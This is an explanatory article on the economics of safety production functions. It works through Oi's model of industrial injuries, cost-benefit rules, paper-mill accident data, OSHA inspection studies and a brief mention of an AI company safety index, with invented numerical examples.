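# The safety production function: how economists model what spending and staffing do for safety

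## What a safety production function is

A safety production function relates the inputs that an organisation or society devotes to safety, such as money, staff, equipment and care, to the level of safety it achieves. Economists use it to work out how much harm one more dollar or safety officer would prevent. They formalised the idea in the 1970s in work on industrial accidents. Researchers have since applied it to hospitals, roads, computer networks, airlines, nuclear plants and, recently, artificial intelligence.

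### From felled trees to uninjured workers

An ordinary production function relates inputs to the most output they can produce. The textbook chapter *Production in the Short Run* uses the example of lumberjacks who share a single two-person saw. One lumberjack fells 4 trees, two fell 10, three fell 12, and four or five fell 13. The production function is Q = f(L, K), where Q is the number of trees, L the number of lumberjacks and K the equipment. Because there is only one saw, K is fixed and the number of trees depends only on L.

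Now put safety in the place of the trees:

safety = f(spending, staff, equipment, care)

Care is on the list because, as Butler and Park (2005) point out, a firm can prevent accidents either by giving workers stronger reasons to be careful or by changing the equipment and procedures around them. Spending fits the list slightly awkwardly because it improves safety only through what it buys. An analyst who enters safety officers under "staff" and their salaries under "spending" has counted them twice. In practice, a study tends to use either a sum of money or a count of physical inputs. The sum of money should also include the value of lost output, such as what a factory gives up when it slows its assembly line to prevent accidents.

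Safety is harder to count than trees, because it consists in something not happening. Analysts therefore often turn the function round and count the harm. The result is a risk function, which has the probability of harm as its output and falls as the inputs rise. Suppose that a factory has 1,000 workers and that 30 of them suffer an injury in the course of a year. The other 970 do not. Measured as safety, the factory achieves 97 percent; measured as risk, 3 percent. Every worker belongs to one group or the other, so

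risk = 1 − safety = 1 − f(spending, staff, equipment, care)

and whatever raises safety by one percentage point lowers risk by one percentage point. The economist Walter Oi, in *On the Economics of Industrial Safety* (1974), set out both versions, with uninjured workers as the thing that the firm "produces". He also let a single probability stand for every kind of injury, from bruises to deaths, and said openly that this was a simplification. It matters in practice, since a measure that prevents many bruises may do nothing about deaths.

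### The basic terms

Numbers from an imaginary factory can illustrate most of the terms. The factory has 1,000 workers and constant output, and its managers spend each sum as effectively as they can.

| Safety spending per year | Injured workers | Uninjured workers | Injuries prevented by the last $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 90 | 910 | – |
| $100,000 | 50 | 950 | 40 |
| $200,000 | 30 | 970 | 20 |
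| $300,000 | 20 | 980 | 10 |
| $400,000 | 15 | 985 | 5 |

The last column shows the **marginal product** of safety spending, which is the extra safety gained from one more unit of an input with the other inputs held fixed. The third $100,000 has a marginal product of 10 prevented injuries.

**Diminishing returns** means that the marginal product falls as more of the input is used, here from 40 to 20 to 10 to 5. The marginal product can rise first, as it did with the lumberjacks. The second man added 6 trees, compared with the first man's 4, because the saw needs two people, and later men added only 2, 1 and 0. A safety check that needs two inspectors would follow the same pattern. An economics textbook from Macmillan stresses that diminishing returns assumes "other things equal". Extra workers on a ten-acre farm add less and less because each has a smaller share of the land, and this reasoning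 no longer applies if the farm grows too. In a factory, a second safety officer may be worth much more if the firm also buys the guards that the officer recommends. Oi called diminishing returns a plausible assumption for safety spending, and it remains an assumption until someone measures the particular case.

**Elasticity** is the percentage change in the output when an input rises by one percent. If 10 percent more spending cuts injuries by 3 percent, the elasticity of injuries with respect to spending is −0.3. Here the choice between measuring safety and measuring risk changes the number, though not the facts. When the imaginary factory goes from $200,000 to $300,000, spending rises by half and injuries fall by a third, so the elasticity over that step is about −0.7. The number of uninjured workers rises from 970 to 980, or about one percent, so its elasticity is only 0.02. A reader who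 sees only the second figure could easily conclude that the money was wasted.

**Irreducible risk** is the risk that would remain however much the factory spent. If each further $100,000 prevents half as many injuries as the one before, the numbers continue to 12.5, then 11.25, but never fall below 10. The irreducible risk is then 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* calls accidents "unavoidable by-products of production processes", and cites figures that put refuse collection, drilling and tunnelling, and logging at four to five times the risk of the average manufacturing job. Some of that gap may reflect what firms in those trades spend, but the work itself is also more dangerous. The risk is irreducible only if the activity continues with current technology, since a company could eliminate its tunnelling injuries by giving up tunnelling.

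**Exposure** is the number of hours, trips, patients or uses during which harm could occur. Seven injuries in a year is a worse record for a workshop than for a shipyard, where people work far more hours in total, so a count of injuries means little until it is divided by exposure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles injury figures, gives the example of a fictitious manufacturer with 7 injuries and illnesses in 400,000 hours of work. It multiplies 7 by 200,000, the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divides by 400,000 to get 3.5 cases per 100 full-time workers. If the same 7 cases had occurred in 200,000 hours, the rate would have been 7.

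Some harms can happen only once, such as the failure of a part that nobody can repair. The natural measure for these is the **hazard rate**, the probability per unit of time that the harm occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering, defines it as the limit of this conditional probability divided by the length of the time interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero. With a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of failure in the coming month is about 1 in 600. If H is the hazard rate added up over a whole period, the chance of getting through that period without the harm is exp(−H), as IEEE's *Hazard Function* sets out. At 2 percent a year for 50 years, H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. Spending that halved the hazard rate to 1 percent a year would raise that chance to 61 percent.

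The **production frontier** is the most safety and output obtainable from given inputs. In the table, a factory that spends $200,000 has 30 injured workers. A second factory with the same workforce, work, output and budget but 40 injured workers is inside the frontier, and it could prevent 10 injuries without spending more or slowing its line. The textbook function describes only the frontier, and real organisations may not be on it. In *Fuzzy Frontiers of Production*, a study of eleven firms in one industry, Ichniowski argued that a model that puts every firm on a well-defined frontier could not fully explain their accident records.

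### Values, rules and scores

The safety production function is separate from the value people place on safety, though people who argue about safety spending often confuse the two. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The department derives such a value from what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death, according to its *Departmental guidance* (2021) on preventing fatalities and injuries. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price at which anyone would sell their life. Oi makes the same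 distinction with a worker called Jones, arguing that the relevant amount is what 100 Joneses would demand to take a job if one of them was almost certain to lose a leg, not what one Jones would demand if he was sure to lose his.

The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. It has since risen with prices and incomes. The increase makes a crash barrier worth more without changing how many deaths it prevents.

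A cost-benefit rule needs both pieces of information. Oi adopts the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's version, which is to minimise the sum of accident costs and prevention costs. In the simple case, this means spending until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Suppose that an injury at the imaginary factory costs $12,000, all losses included. The third $100,000 of spending prevents 10 injuries, worth $120,000, but the fourth prevents only 5, worth $60,000. Under the rule, spending therefore stops at $300,000, leaving 20 injuries a year. If an injury cost $6,000, spending would stop at $200,000, leaving 30, even though the table would be the same. Two people can therefore agree completely about what safety spending achieves and still disagree about how much to spend.

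Readers can also mistake safety scores and audits for measurements of the output. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, assesses the safety practices of nine AI companies. Seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators, based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66 and OpenAI second with 2.28. These scores are not in units of harm, and eWeek cautions in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that they do not certify how safely any model performs in use. One of the six domains covers current harms, so the total combines some information about the output with a good deal about the inputs. That may suit a reader comparing how companies are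 run, but finding out whether the practices reduce harm requires measuring the inputs and the output separately.

A recorded input can be a poor guide to realised safety, meaning harm that does or does not occur in use. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms a 5 percent discount on their workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates at participating firms fell no faster than at other firms. Injuries did fall at firms that trained their committee members, as the rules required, but so many firms ignored this and other requirements that the programme as a whole had no detectable effect. An economist who used certification as the input would have found a flat production function and might have concluded that safety committees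 are useless, when the input that mattered seems to have been training.

### When danger attracts spending

Liu and colleagues also found that firms with higher injury rates were more likely to join. This points to the most common error in estimating a safety production function, reverse causation, in which danger leads firms to spend more on safety and the spending then appears to cause the danger. For example, say a quarry and a warehouse each have 1,000 workers. Without safety officers, the quarry would have 90 injuries a year and the warehouse 20. Because its injury rate is high, the quarry's managers hire four officers, who bring injuries down to 50, while the warehouse's managers hire none. A researcher who compares the two sites could conclude that the four officers cause 30 injuries a year. They actually prevent 40, but the researcher can't observe how many injuries the quarry would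 have had without them.

Waehrer and Miller (2009), in *Does Safety Training Reduce Work Injury in the United States?*, matched two government surveys from 1993 covering 2,358 American workplaces. Workplaces with formal safety training had 2.1 injuries with lost workdays per 100 full-time workers, compared with 1.2 in those without. After adjusting for industry, size and many other characteristics, the rate was still 17 percent higher with training. Waehrer and Miller thought it unreasonable to conclude that training injures people, so they considered whether workplaces with bad records adopt training or trained workers report more of their injuries. The pattern was consistent with the first explanation in large workplaces and the second in small ones. Among all workplaces that had reported at least one injury, the rate was 24 percent lower with training, though this estimate fell just short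 of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The bias can also make an input look more effective than it is. Careful firms may offer training and take many other sensible precautions, and a simple comparison then credits the training with the effects of all of them. Statistical controls help only with recorded differences. A better remedy is to find a case where chance decided who got the input. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they had not picked.

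### Questions to ask of any case

A claim that more money or staff would make something safer depends first on what counts as an input, including whether production lost to slower work is counted. It also depends on whether the output is the harm itself or a proxy such as near misses or failed tests, which is easier to count but can improve while the harm stays the same. The shape of the function describes how quickly returns diminish, whether some minimum must be in place before anything works, and how much risk is irreducible. People's responses can make an input less effective in practice than on paper. Workers who trust a new guard may take less care, and a thief who meets a better lock may try another door or bring better tools. The evidence matters too, because the same equation can combine figures from a randomised comparison, a survey of firms that chose their own spending, and a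 modeller's assumptions, all reported with the same precision despite differences in reliability.

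## Factory injuries: the model of the 1970s

The injury rate in American manufacturing fell from 24.2 per million hours worked in 1926 to 12.0 in 1960, then rose to 15.2 by 1970. The National Safety Council, which compiles accident statistics, reported 14,000 deaths and more than two million injuries at work each year. In 1970 Congress passed a law that led to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that sets safety rules and inspects workplaces. Oi complained that the case for more safety had largely neglected the cost of preventing accidents.

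Economists tried to fill that gap by treating accidents as something that firms produce along with their goods. An older study, *Safety and Production*, had already described a rise in industrial hazard as a by-product of more intense production. Hazard per hour of work had gone up, but output per hour had gone up much faster, so hazard per unit of output had fallen.

### From fault to cost

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi set out the aim of minimising the sum of accident costs and prevention costs. This aim implies that a society can have too few accidents as well as too many. Oi gives the example of a legal limit on the height of skyscrapers, which would surely reduce deaths among construction workers but might well leave people worse off overall.

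Judges already had a similar comparison. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula, which Chelius (1974) quotes in *The Control of Industrial Accidents*. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of taking precautions, the owner is liable for failing to take them when B is less than P × L. Suppose a handrail costs $300 a year and that, without it, there is a 2 percent chance each year of a fall costing $20,000. The expected loss is $400, so leaving out the rail is negligent. This assumes that the rail prevents every such fall. If it prevents only half of them, it saves $200 a year, which is less than it costs. When B is compared with the expected loss a precaution would prevent, the Hand formula, applied to one precaution at a time, selects the same precautions as Calabresi's aim. Chelius follows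 the legal scholar Richard Posner in considering the formula economically efficient.

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972) described the choice from the point of view of the person at risk. They called a costly effort to make a loss less likely "self-protection", and an effort to make it smaller "self-insurance". A machine guard is mainly self-protection, and a first-aid room is mainly self-insurance. The health economics blog Healthcare Economist writes their probability of loss as p(e), which falls as effort e rises, so their model already includes a risk function with a single input.

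In 1973, Robert Smith used a regression to study how injury rates in manufacturing changed over time. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while the others stay fixed. The journal *Law and Contemporary Problems* published the papers by Oi and Chelius in a 1974 issue titled *Occupational Safety and Health*, along with one by Smith on an "injury tax", a charge that firms would pay for each injury.

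### Goods and injuries from the same inputs

Oi starts with an imaginary economy that has one risky industry and one safe one, and in which nobody can make a dangerous job safer. Consumers still affect the number of injuries, because what they buy determines how many people work in the risky industry. If households decide to have their rubbish collected three times a week, more people will work in refuse collection and more will get hurt. Oi would call such an increase optimal if employers and workers take the full cost of the injuries into account.

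He then lets firms influence the risk. In his production function, labour and equipment produce both goods and injuries, which is called joint production. For a given outlay, a firm can have more uninjured workers only by making less of its product. This assumes that firms already use their inputs well, which the paper mills in the next section put in doubt.

The firm can make this trade by paying for guards, safety engineers and new employees' time at lectures on safe working. It can also change how it works, for example by slowing the assembly line or giving generous sick leave so that people do not come back before they have recovered. Oi's safety expenditure, S, includes both purchases and lost output, although only the purchases appear in the accounts as safety costs.

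Suppose a factory spends $330 per worker on guards and inspectors and loses $250 of output per worker by running its line more slowly. Its accounts show only the $330, but S includes the lost output and is $580. A researcher who relied on the accounts would credit the guards and inspectors with preventing injuries that the slower line had prevented. Another factory that followed the researcher's advice would expect the same safety record for little more than half the real cost.

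Oi assumes that the firm picks the cheapest mix of purchases and changes in practice for any level of risk. He can then write the risk function as

π = g(S, L)

where π is a worker's risk of injury, S is the firm's total safety expenditure and L is the number of workers. If L stays fixed, π falls as S rises. If S stays fixed, π rises with L, because the same money has to protect more people.

A footnote in his paper derives this from the version that counts uninjured workers. Let A be the number of injured workers and B = L − A the number of uninjured ones. (This B and L have nothing to do with the letters in Hand's formula.) Then

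B = f(S, L)

B rises with both inputs. If doubling S and L together exactly doubles B, the share of workers who escape injury depends only on spending per worker, so B/L = h(S/L) for some increasing function h. The risk is then

π = A/L = 1 − h(S/L)

Doubling both inputs may do better than that. An engineer who has designed a guard for one machine can use the design on a hundred, which would give large firms more protection for the same spending per worker. Oi's figures for 1968–70 fit this idea only in part. In the primary metals industry, plants with 50 to 99 employees had 53.6 injuries per million hours, compared with 2.7 in plants with 2,500 or more. But the smallest plants, with fewer than 20 employees, had 30.1, which economies of scale cannot explain. A New York survey showed that large establishments were more likely to have safety staff but had fewer per employee. Oi did not believe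 that these staff accounted for the low injury rates, because each would have had to prevent an implausibly large number of injuries.

### A worked optimum

An invented example shows how the model settles on a level of spending. Let S now stand for dollars per worker per year, and suppose that

π = 0.02 + 0.08e^(−S/500)

With no spending, the risk is 10 percent, and the irreducible risk is 2 percent. Each injury costs $20,000, counting every loss to the worker and the firm, so the total cost per worker is

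S + 20,000π = S + 400 + 1,600e^(−S/500)

| Safety expenditure per worker | Risk of injury | Expected injury cost per worker | Total cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10.0% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $250 | 6.9% | $1,370 | $1,620 |
| $580 | 4.5% | $900 | $1,480 |
| $1,000 | 3.1% | $620 | $1,620 |
| $1,500 | 2.4% | $480 | $1,980 |

The derivative of the injury cost shows that one more dollar of safety spending reduces injury costs by 3.2e^(−S/500) dollars, which is $3.20 for the first dollar and 16 cents when the factory already spends $1,500. Total cost is lowest where the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, at S = 500 × ln 3.2, or about $580. At that level of spending, the risk is 4.5 percent and the total cost is about $1,480.

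The total cost per worker is $2,000 if the factory spends nothing on safety and about $1,980 if it spends $1,500. In a factory with 1,000 workers, however, spending nothing means 100 injuries a year, and spending $1,500 per worker means 24. The two options are nearly equal under Calabresi's aim, because a dollar of injury counts the same as a dollar of prevention. People who find that hard to accept may think $20,000 is too low a figure for an injury, or they may reject the aim itself.

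The example also shows why the function includes employment. A factory with 100 workers that spends $58,000 on safety is at the optimum. If it hires another 100 workers and keeps the same safety budget, spending per worker falls to $290 and the risk rises from 4.5 to about 6.5 percent.

In a real factory, it is hard to find out how many accidents the next dollar of safety spending would prevent. Oi gives the hypothetical case of a landing without a railing where 50 accidents happen in a year. If the landing is part of a staircase, the benefit of a railing is the drop in accidents on the whole staircase. That drop may be well below 50, because some of the less agile workers who used to fall at the landing will now get past it and fall on the steps below. Assuming that the railing would prevent all 50 accidents is the sort of mistake Oi had noticed in unpublished studies of proposed safety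 standards.

### Why a firm would spend the right amount, or too little

No manager has to add up society's costs for the model to work. Oi's firm minimises only its own costs:

[Fπ + W(π)]L + S

F is the firm's direct cost of an injury, from damaged machinery and materials and from finding and training a replacement. W(π) is the wage, which rises with the risk if workers want more money for dangerous jobs. Chelius points out that Adam Smith noted such differences in pay in 1776.

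Suppose that in the invented factory F is zero and the whole $20,000 loss falls on the injured worker. Workers who know the risk, and who do not mind the gamble itself, will want an extra $2,000 a year when the risk is 10 percent and $900 when it is 4.5 percent. By spending $580 per worker on safety, the firm saves $1,100 per worker in wages. It stops there because cutting the risk by another tenth of a percentage point would cost about $20 per worker and lower wages by $20, so maximizing profit brings the firm to the social optimum.

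Changing who pays for injuries need not change this result. If the law makes the employer pay the full $20,000, workers no longer need the extra wage, but the firm saves just as much by preventing an injury. Chelius presents this as a case of the Coase theorem, which implies that the amount of safety will be the same whoever bears the liability, if people know the risks and can bargain at no cost.

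Bargaining has costs, though, and people may not know the risks. Suppose that workers underestimate the danger, so that the firm bears only $10,000 of the $20,000 cost of an injury. The firm now minimizes its own costs by spending about $235 per worker on safety, which leaves a 7 percent risk of injury. The total cost, including the half of the injury cost that the firm ignores, is about $1,635 per worker, some $150 more than necessary. With 1,000 workers, there are 70 injuries a year instead of 45. If the firm bore less than $6,250 of the cost of an injury, it would spend nothing on safety, because even the first dollar spent would save it less than a dollar. Oi makes a similar point about workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance that pays injured employees. The premiums may reflect a firm's injury record, but they will not change its behaviour much if they are only a small part of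 what injuries cost.

In Oi's account, the firm's choice is socially optimal provided that it faces the full cost of an extra injury to everyone affected, and that it knows and uses the cheapest ways of preventing injuries. A firm that underestimates how well safety measures work will spend too little on them even if it faces the full cost of every injury.

Evidence from the time conflicts on whether wages reflect danger. Oi cites work by Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, who found higher wages in more dangerous occupations after allowing for differences such as age and education. He also cites a study of large railroads in which pay differences between companies roughly matched the wages that workers could expect to lose through injury. Chelius, however, examined 2,627 manufacturing plants in 13 states in 1967 and found no sign of extra pay for risk, possibly because he used figures for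 whole plants. Risks seem to differ more between occupations in the same industry than between industries, so a plant's average wage could hide a premium that goes only to workers on its most dangerous machines.

Workers seem to have had a fair idea of which industries were dangerous. In a Michigan survey that Oi mentions, the industries whose workers thought their jobs risky were mostly those with higher injury rates. But the model requires workers to know more than this, down to the difference between a 4 percent risk at one factory and a 6 percent risk at another. Oi ended his paper unable to say whether American injury rates were above or below the optimum.

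### One number for many injuries

The model uses a single probability and, in the invented example, a single cost per injury, but real injuries differ in severity. The National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws' *Industrial Injuries and Their Consequences* (1973) gives both a frequency rate, the number of disabling injuries per million hours, and a severity rate, the number of days lost per million hours. In 1970, manufacturing as a whole had 15.2 injuries and 759 lost days per million hours, while makers of ordnance had 9.8 and 284. Ordnance makers were therefore about a third safer than average by frequency and nearly two-thirds safer by severity.

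The two kinds of measure sometimes rank groups of workers in opposite order. In California in 1968, men aged 20 to 24 had about 50 non-fatal injuries per 1,000 employed, and men aged 45 to 54 had about 26. But in the state's figures for 1965, the rate of deaths at work was 14.4 per 100,000 among people aged 20 to 24 and 21.6 among those aged 50 to 54. A firm that replaced young workers with older ones might lower its π but have more deaths.

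Oi's reply was that he could have used a separate probability for each kind of injury, but that his modest aims did not require it. The extension is easy to write down. With n kinds of injury, each with its own probability and cost, the quantity to minimise is

S + c₁π₁(S) + c₂π₂(S) + … + cₙπₙ(S)

A single number gives the same answer if safety spending reduces every kind of injury in the same proportion, because the average cost of an injury then stays the same however many the firm prevents. It is misleading if the spending mostly prevents the cheaper kinds. Suppose an average injury at the invented factory still costs $20,000, but new guards prevent only cuts, which cost $5,000 each. The first dollar spent on guards then saves 80 cents rather than $3.20, so the guards are not worth buying on these figures.

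The simplification does little harm in a theoretical argument about wages and liability, but it can badly distort an estimate of a particular safety measure's value. Chelius worked around the problem by using three versions of the injury rate: all disabling injuries, injuries that caused at least four lost working days, and total days lost.

### The care that workers take

Neither S nor L measures how carefully people work. Chelius treats care as a scarce resource, much like a machine guard, because people have to give something up for it. A driver may leave his seat belt off to save time or to avoid creasing his clothes. A Wisconsin study that Oi quotes attributed nearly 45 percent of the accidents in its sample to workers' own actions and less than 25 percent to physical hazards that an inspector could identify. The exact split is uncertain because, according to Chelius, analysts of the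 period could not agree on how to assign accidents even to such broad causes.

A fuller risk function would include care, c, as a third input: π = g(S, L, c). This function is hard to estimate because c may change along with S. Firms that buy more guards may also attract careful workers, or workers may relax once the guards are in place, as drivers may do in safer cars.

One answer is that employers can pay workers to be careful. Chelius imagines a type of accident that new machinery would prevent, but that more careful work would prevent more cheaply. Workers will take that care on their own if they bear the cost of the accident, and the employer will pay them to take it if the employer bears the cost. The payment is then part of S like any other. This works only if the employer can tell whether the workers are being careful, which in many jobs would take a great deal of supervision.

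Oi's two conditions for a social optimum assume that negligent workers cause the same fraction of accidents in every industry and that employers cannot change that fraction. He then dropped this assumption and accepted that workers who underestimate the full cost of accidents will take too little care. As a result, injuries will exceed the optimum even if every employer spends the right amount.

Economists could look for this effect in workers' compensation. When American states were considering the first compensation laws, most of their investigating committees expected them to reduce the number and severity of injuries, according to the same commission's *Occupational Safety and Workmen's Compensation* (1973). Making employers pay would encourage them to spend on safety. But compensation also reduces what workers lose if they are careless, a problem known as moral hazard. In his 1967 data,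 Chelius found more injuries in states where employers had to cover a larger share of the costs.

Reduced care is one possible explanation. Chelius offered two others, that employers may mind uncertain losses less than workers do, or may be able to insure against them more cheaply. Either would weaken the reason to prevent accidents once employers bore the cost. He tested none of the three. Oi called the finding highly tentative, partly because injury counts at a single plant vary a lot from year to year and Chelius had only one year's data. The finding shows that the committees' expectation could not be taken for granted, but not that compensation made workers careless.

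Company records do reflect part of what workers contribute to safety, because new employees make more mistakes. In the studies that Oi cites, workers with one month in a job had one and a half to two times the injury rate of those with six months. He gives an example of two firms with the same technology. In one, 10 percent of workers are inexperienced; in the other, which has higher turnover, 40 percent are. If inexperienced workers get hurt twice as often, the second firm's injury rate will be 27 percent higher. An analyst who knew only each firm's headcount and spending on guards could easily attribute the difference to the guards by mistake.

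Oi cites Smith's regression, among others, as showing the same pattern over time, with injury rates in manufacturing rising when firms hired more new workers. Oi therefore suggested that keeping employees longer might prevent more accidents than government standards and inspections would.

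## Paper mills and inspections: why equal spending gives unequal safety

Oi's trade-off, in which a firm must give up output to have fewer injuries, assumes that the firm is already on its production frontier. Casey Ichniowski tested this assumption in *Fuzzy Frontiers of Production* (1984), using monthly records from paper mills. Mills on the frontier should produce more paper in months with more accidents, after adjusting for inputs, but he found that they produced less in those months.

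### Accidents and output

The records ran from January 1976 to September 1982 and came from eleven mills, or ten according to one passage in the paper. Ichniowski left out months with strikes, which gave him 545 monthly observations. He visited the mills to learn how each one made paper, and then estimated a production function that in outline is

ln Q = constant + capital + b₁L + b₂E + b₃AC + error

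where Q is tons of paper, L the logarithm of hours worked by hourly staff, E the logarithm of energy used, and AC the accident rate. "Capital" stands for a long list of terms that cover the number and value of the paper machines and the value of nine other kinds of asset. Further terms allow for differences in product and process, such as whether a mill made its own pulp or bought it. AC is the number of injuries per full-time worker per year, counting those that needed a doctor or cost working time. It averaged 0.071, or about 7 injuries per 100 workers.

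The equation accounts for more than 95 percent of the variation in output. Ichniowski designed it for these mills because a standard production function gave absurd results, including a negative effect of capital on output. The equation calls for some caution because he chose its form partly for its results, but the link between accidents and output held in every version he reported.

His main estimate of b₃ was −0.252, with a standard error of 0.108. A mill with 10 more injuries per 100 workers therefore made about 2.5 percent less paper from the same inputs. The estimate was slightly smaller when he compared each mill with itself in other months, and slightly larger when he adjusted for the year and season and compared different mills. Using the smallest estimate, he calculated that output was 1.31 percent lower at the median accident rate than with no accidents, and 2.94 percent lower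 at the 90th percentile.

Such losses are large relative to profit. Nine of the mills had positive operating income in 1980, and one percent more output at no extra cost would have raised that income by an average of 10.9 percent.

Something else might have caused both the accidents and the low output, so Ichniowski collected data on the most likely causes. Mills had more accidents in months when they hired more new workers, as Oi would have expected, and they made less paper around the time they installed new machines. He also controlled for the restart after a strike. With all these controls, the accident coefficient was still between −0.2 and −0.3.

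### Inside the frontier

One explanation consistent with the frontier model is that spending on safety may also raise output, because accidents stop machines and take people away from their work. A mill that spends more on safety may then have a higher frontier. But accidents and output were also linked within individual mills, and Ichniowski found no sign in his visits and interviews that any mill had changed its safety spending much over the period. He therefore considered three explanations that depart further from the textbook model.

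One is chance. The same safety spending leads to no accidents in one month and several in the next, and each accident pushes output below what the mill could have made. If a mill's total inputs stay the same and it devotes an amount s of them to safety, its expected output is

E(Q) = Q_max(s) − expected loss from accidents(s)

Spending more on safety lowers the amount a mill could make without accidents, because it diverts resources from making paper, but it also lowers the amount lost to accidents. Imagine a mill that could make 10,000 tons in a month without accidents and loses 3 percent of this to them on average, so its expected output is 9,700 tons. Its manager moves some workers from production to maintenance, which lowers the accident-free maximum to 9,900 tons but cuts the loss to 1 percent. Expected output rises to about 9,800 tons, and fewer people get hurt.

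Unreliable output can also drive customers away. Paper mills cut, coat and dye paper to each customer's specifications, so they cannot easily fill a late order from stock. A customer who has to wait may go elsewhere, leaving the mill with unused capacity. A manager who looks only at expected output will overlook these lost sales and spend too little on safety.

Managers discover hazards through accidents. Finding a worn step before anyone falls on it might require an expensive search of the whole plant, but repairing it once it is found costs little. Two mills with the same safety budget can therefore have different injury rates because one manager knows better where to spend the money.

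Oi's trade-off still applies, but only after a firm has taken the precautions that pay for themselves. Suppose the imaginary mill could prevent its remaining accidents by giving up another 200 tons of capacity. It would then make 9,700 tons, about 100 fewer than before, and its manager would have to choose between output and safety, as Oi described.

Ichniowski argued that such waste can persist even though competition should make badly run firms lose money and close. A firm makes so many decisions, he said, that it can get some wrong for years, as long as its rivals do too. He thought accidents were only a small part of the shortfall, because the average mill also lost 6 percent of its potential operating days to strikes.

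### Management as an input

Good managers may prevent accidents and also keep the machines running. If so, the accidents need not have caused the low output, because poor management could have caused both. Ichniowski acknowledged that managerial ability is especially hard to control for.

His comparison of each mill with itself rules out part of this explanation. Constant bad management would have kept a mill's output low and its accidents high throughout the seven years, so it could not explain why the mill's worse months for accidents were also its worse months for output. But the comparison does not rule out changes within a mill, such as a new superintendent. A breakdown could also stop production and lead to injuries among the workers who repair the machine.

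A more basic limit of the data is that Ichniowski's equation contains no measure of safety expenditure, although his subtitle refers to "inefficiency in safety expenditures". He knew about spending only from his visits and interviews. His results show that accidents and low output went together, but nobody can calculate from them how many injuries another dollar would have prevented.

An economist could also count managerial skill as an input and conclude that each mill was on its own frontier after all. This is partly a matter of definition, but anyone deciding what to buy needs to know why accidents and low output occur together. If accidents disrupt production, a machine guard that prevents them should raise output. If poor management causes both problems, the guard may do little until the management improves. In either case, the size of the safety budget is a poor measure of how much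 safety it buys. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that gave guards or management training to randomly chosen mills.

Butler and Park use an invented construction firm to show how much management can matter. Five labourers put up a building, supervised by foremen who earn $100,000 each. Each accident costs the firm $30,000. The number of accidents depends on the number of foremen and on the firm's pay policy, which affects how careful the labourers are.

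| Pay policy | Accidents with one foreman | Accidents with two foremen | Accidents with three foremen | Cheapest number of foremen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured workers lose part of their wages | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Injured workers keep their full wages | 16 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Injured workers lose part of their wages, and all workers share profits | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With two foremen, the firm has 2, 4 or 8 accidents depending on the policy. A researcher who recorded only staffing would see three identical firms with very different results. The firm that shares profits has 4 accidents with only one foreman, the same number the first firm has with two. It pays out about $10,000 in profit shares and saves a foreman's salary.

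Some of the difference might come from reporting, because workers who receive full pay while injured may claim for injuries they would otherwise have ignored. Butler and Park also mention an improvement that doesn't raise this doubt. Builders can assemble the frame of a wall flat on the ground instead of piece by piece in the air, which is faster and safer. A manager may learn of this method only by asking the workers.

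### What inspections achieve

If managers overlook precautions that would pay for themselves, an inspector who forces them to act could make a firm safer at little or no cost. Early research on OSHA gave little support to this idea. *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (Bartel and Thomas, 1982) lists several studies, including Viscusi (1979), that found no statistically significant effect on national injury rates. When individual equations in these studies did give significant results, they showed OSHA increasing injuries about as often as reducing them.

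Critics of the agency had two explanations. Firms might be ignoring the rules, since in 1975 the average fine was $26 per violation and the average firm had a 2 percent chance of being inspected, which made the expected fine 52 cents per violation. Or firms might be obeying rules that did little good, because the rules dealt mostly with equipment and many accidents had other causes.

Bartel and Thomas tested both with three linked equations, for inspections, compliance and injuries. They describe the injury equation as a production function for worker safety, with compliance as an input. Their data were averages for manufacturing industries in 22 states from 1974 to 1978, and they measured non-compliance by fines per inspection. They estimated that 10 percent more inspections would eventually raise compliance by 4.7 percent, but that a 10 percent fall in non-compliance reduced lost workdays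 by only about 0.9 percent. Multiplying the two effects gives −0.04 as the elasticity of lost workdays with respect to inspections.

They calculated that lost workdays would fall by only 8.5 percent even if every firm obeyed every rule. The figure is rough because it extends a slope estimated at ordinary levels of compliance to full compliance. But it fits the opinion of a panel of Californian engineers, who judged in 1974 that a fully effective government programme could have prevented 18.4 percent of injuries. On this evidence, the required inputs had only a weak effect on safety.

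Bartel and Thomas thought that earlier researchers had missed the effect because of reverse causation, since OSHA deliberately sent its inspectors to dangerous industries. Their equations correct for this only if some of the factors that predict inspections have no direct effect on injuries. One of those factors is profitability, which may well affect safety directly. Viscusi (1986), in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation, 1973-1983*, found no evidence of endogeneity, the class of problems that includes reverse causation. His results were nonetheless more favourable to OSHA than most earlier ones. He found a modest reduction in injuries and illnesses that caused lost workdays, but no equally reliable effect on his other measures of risk.

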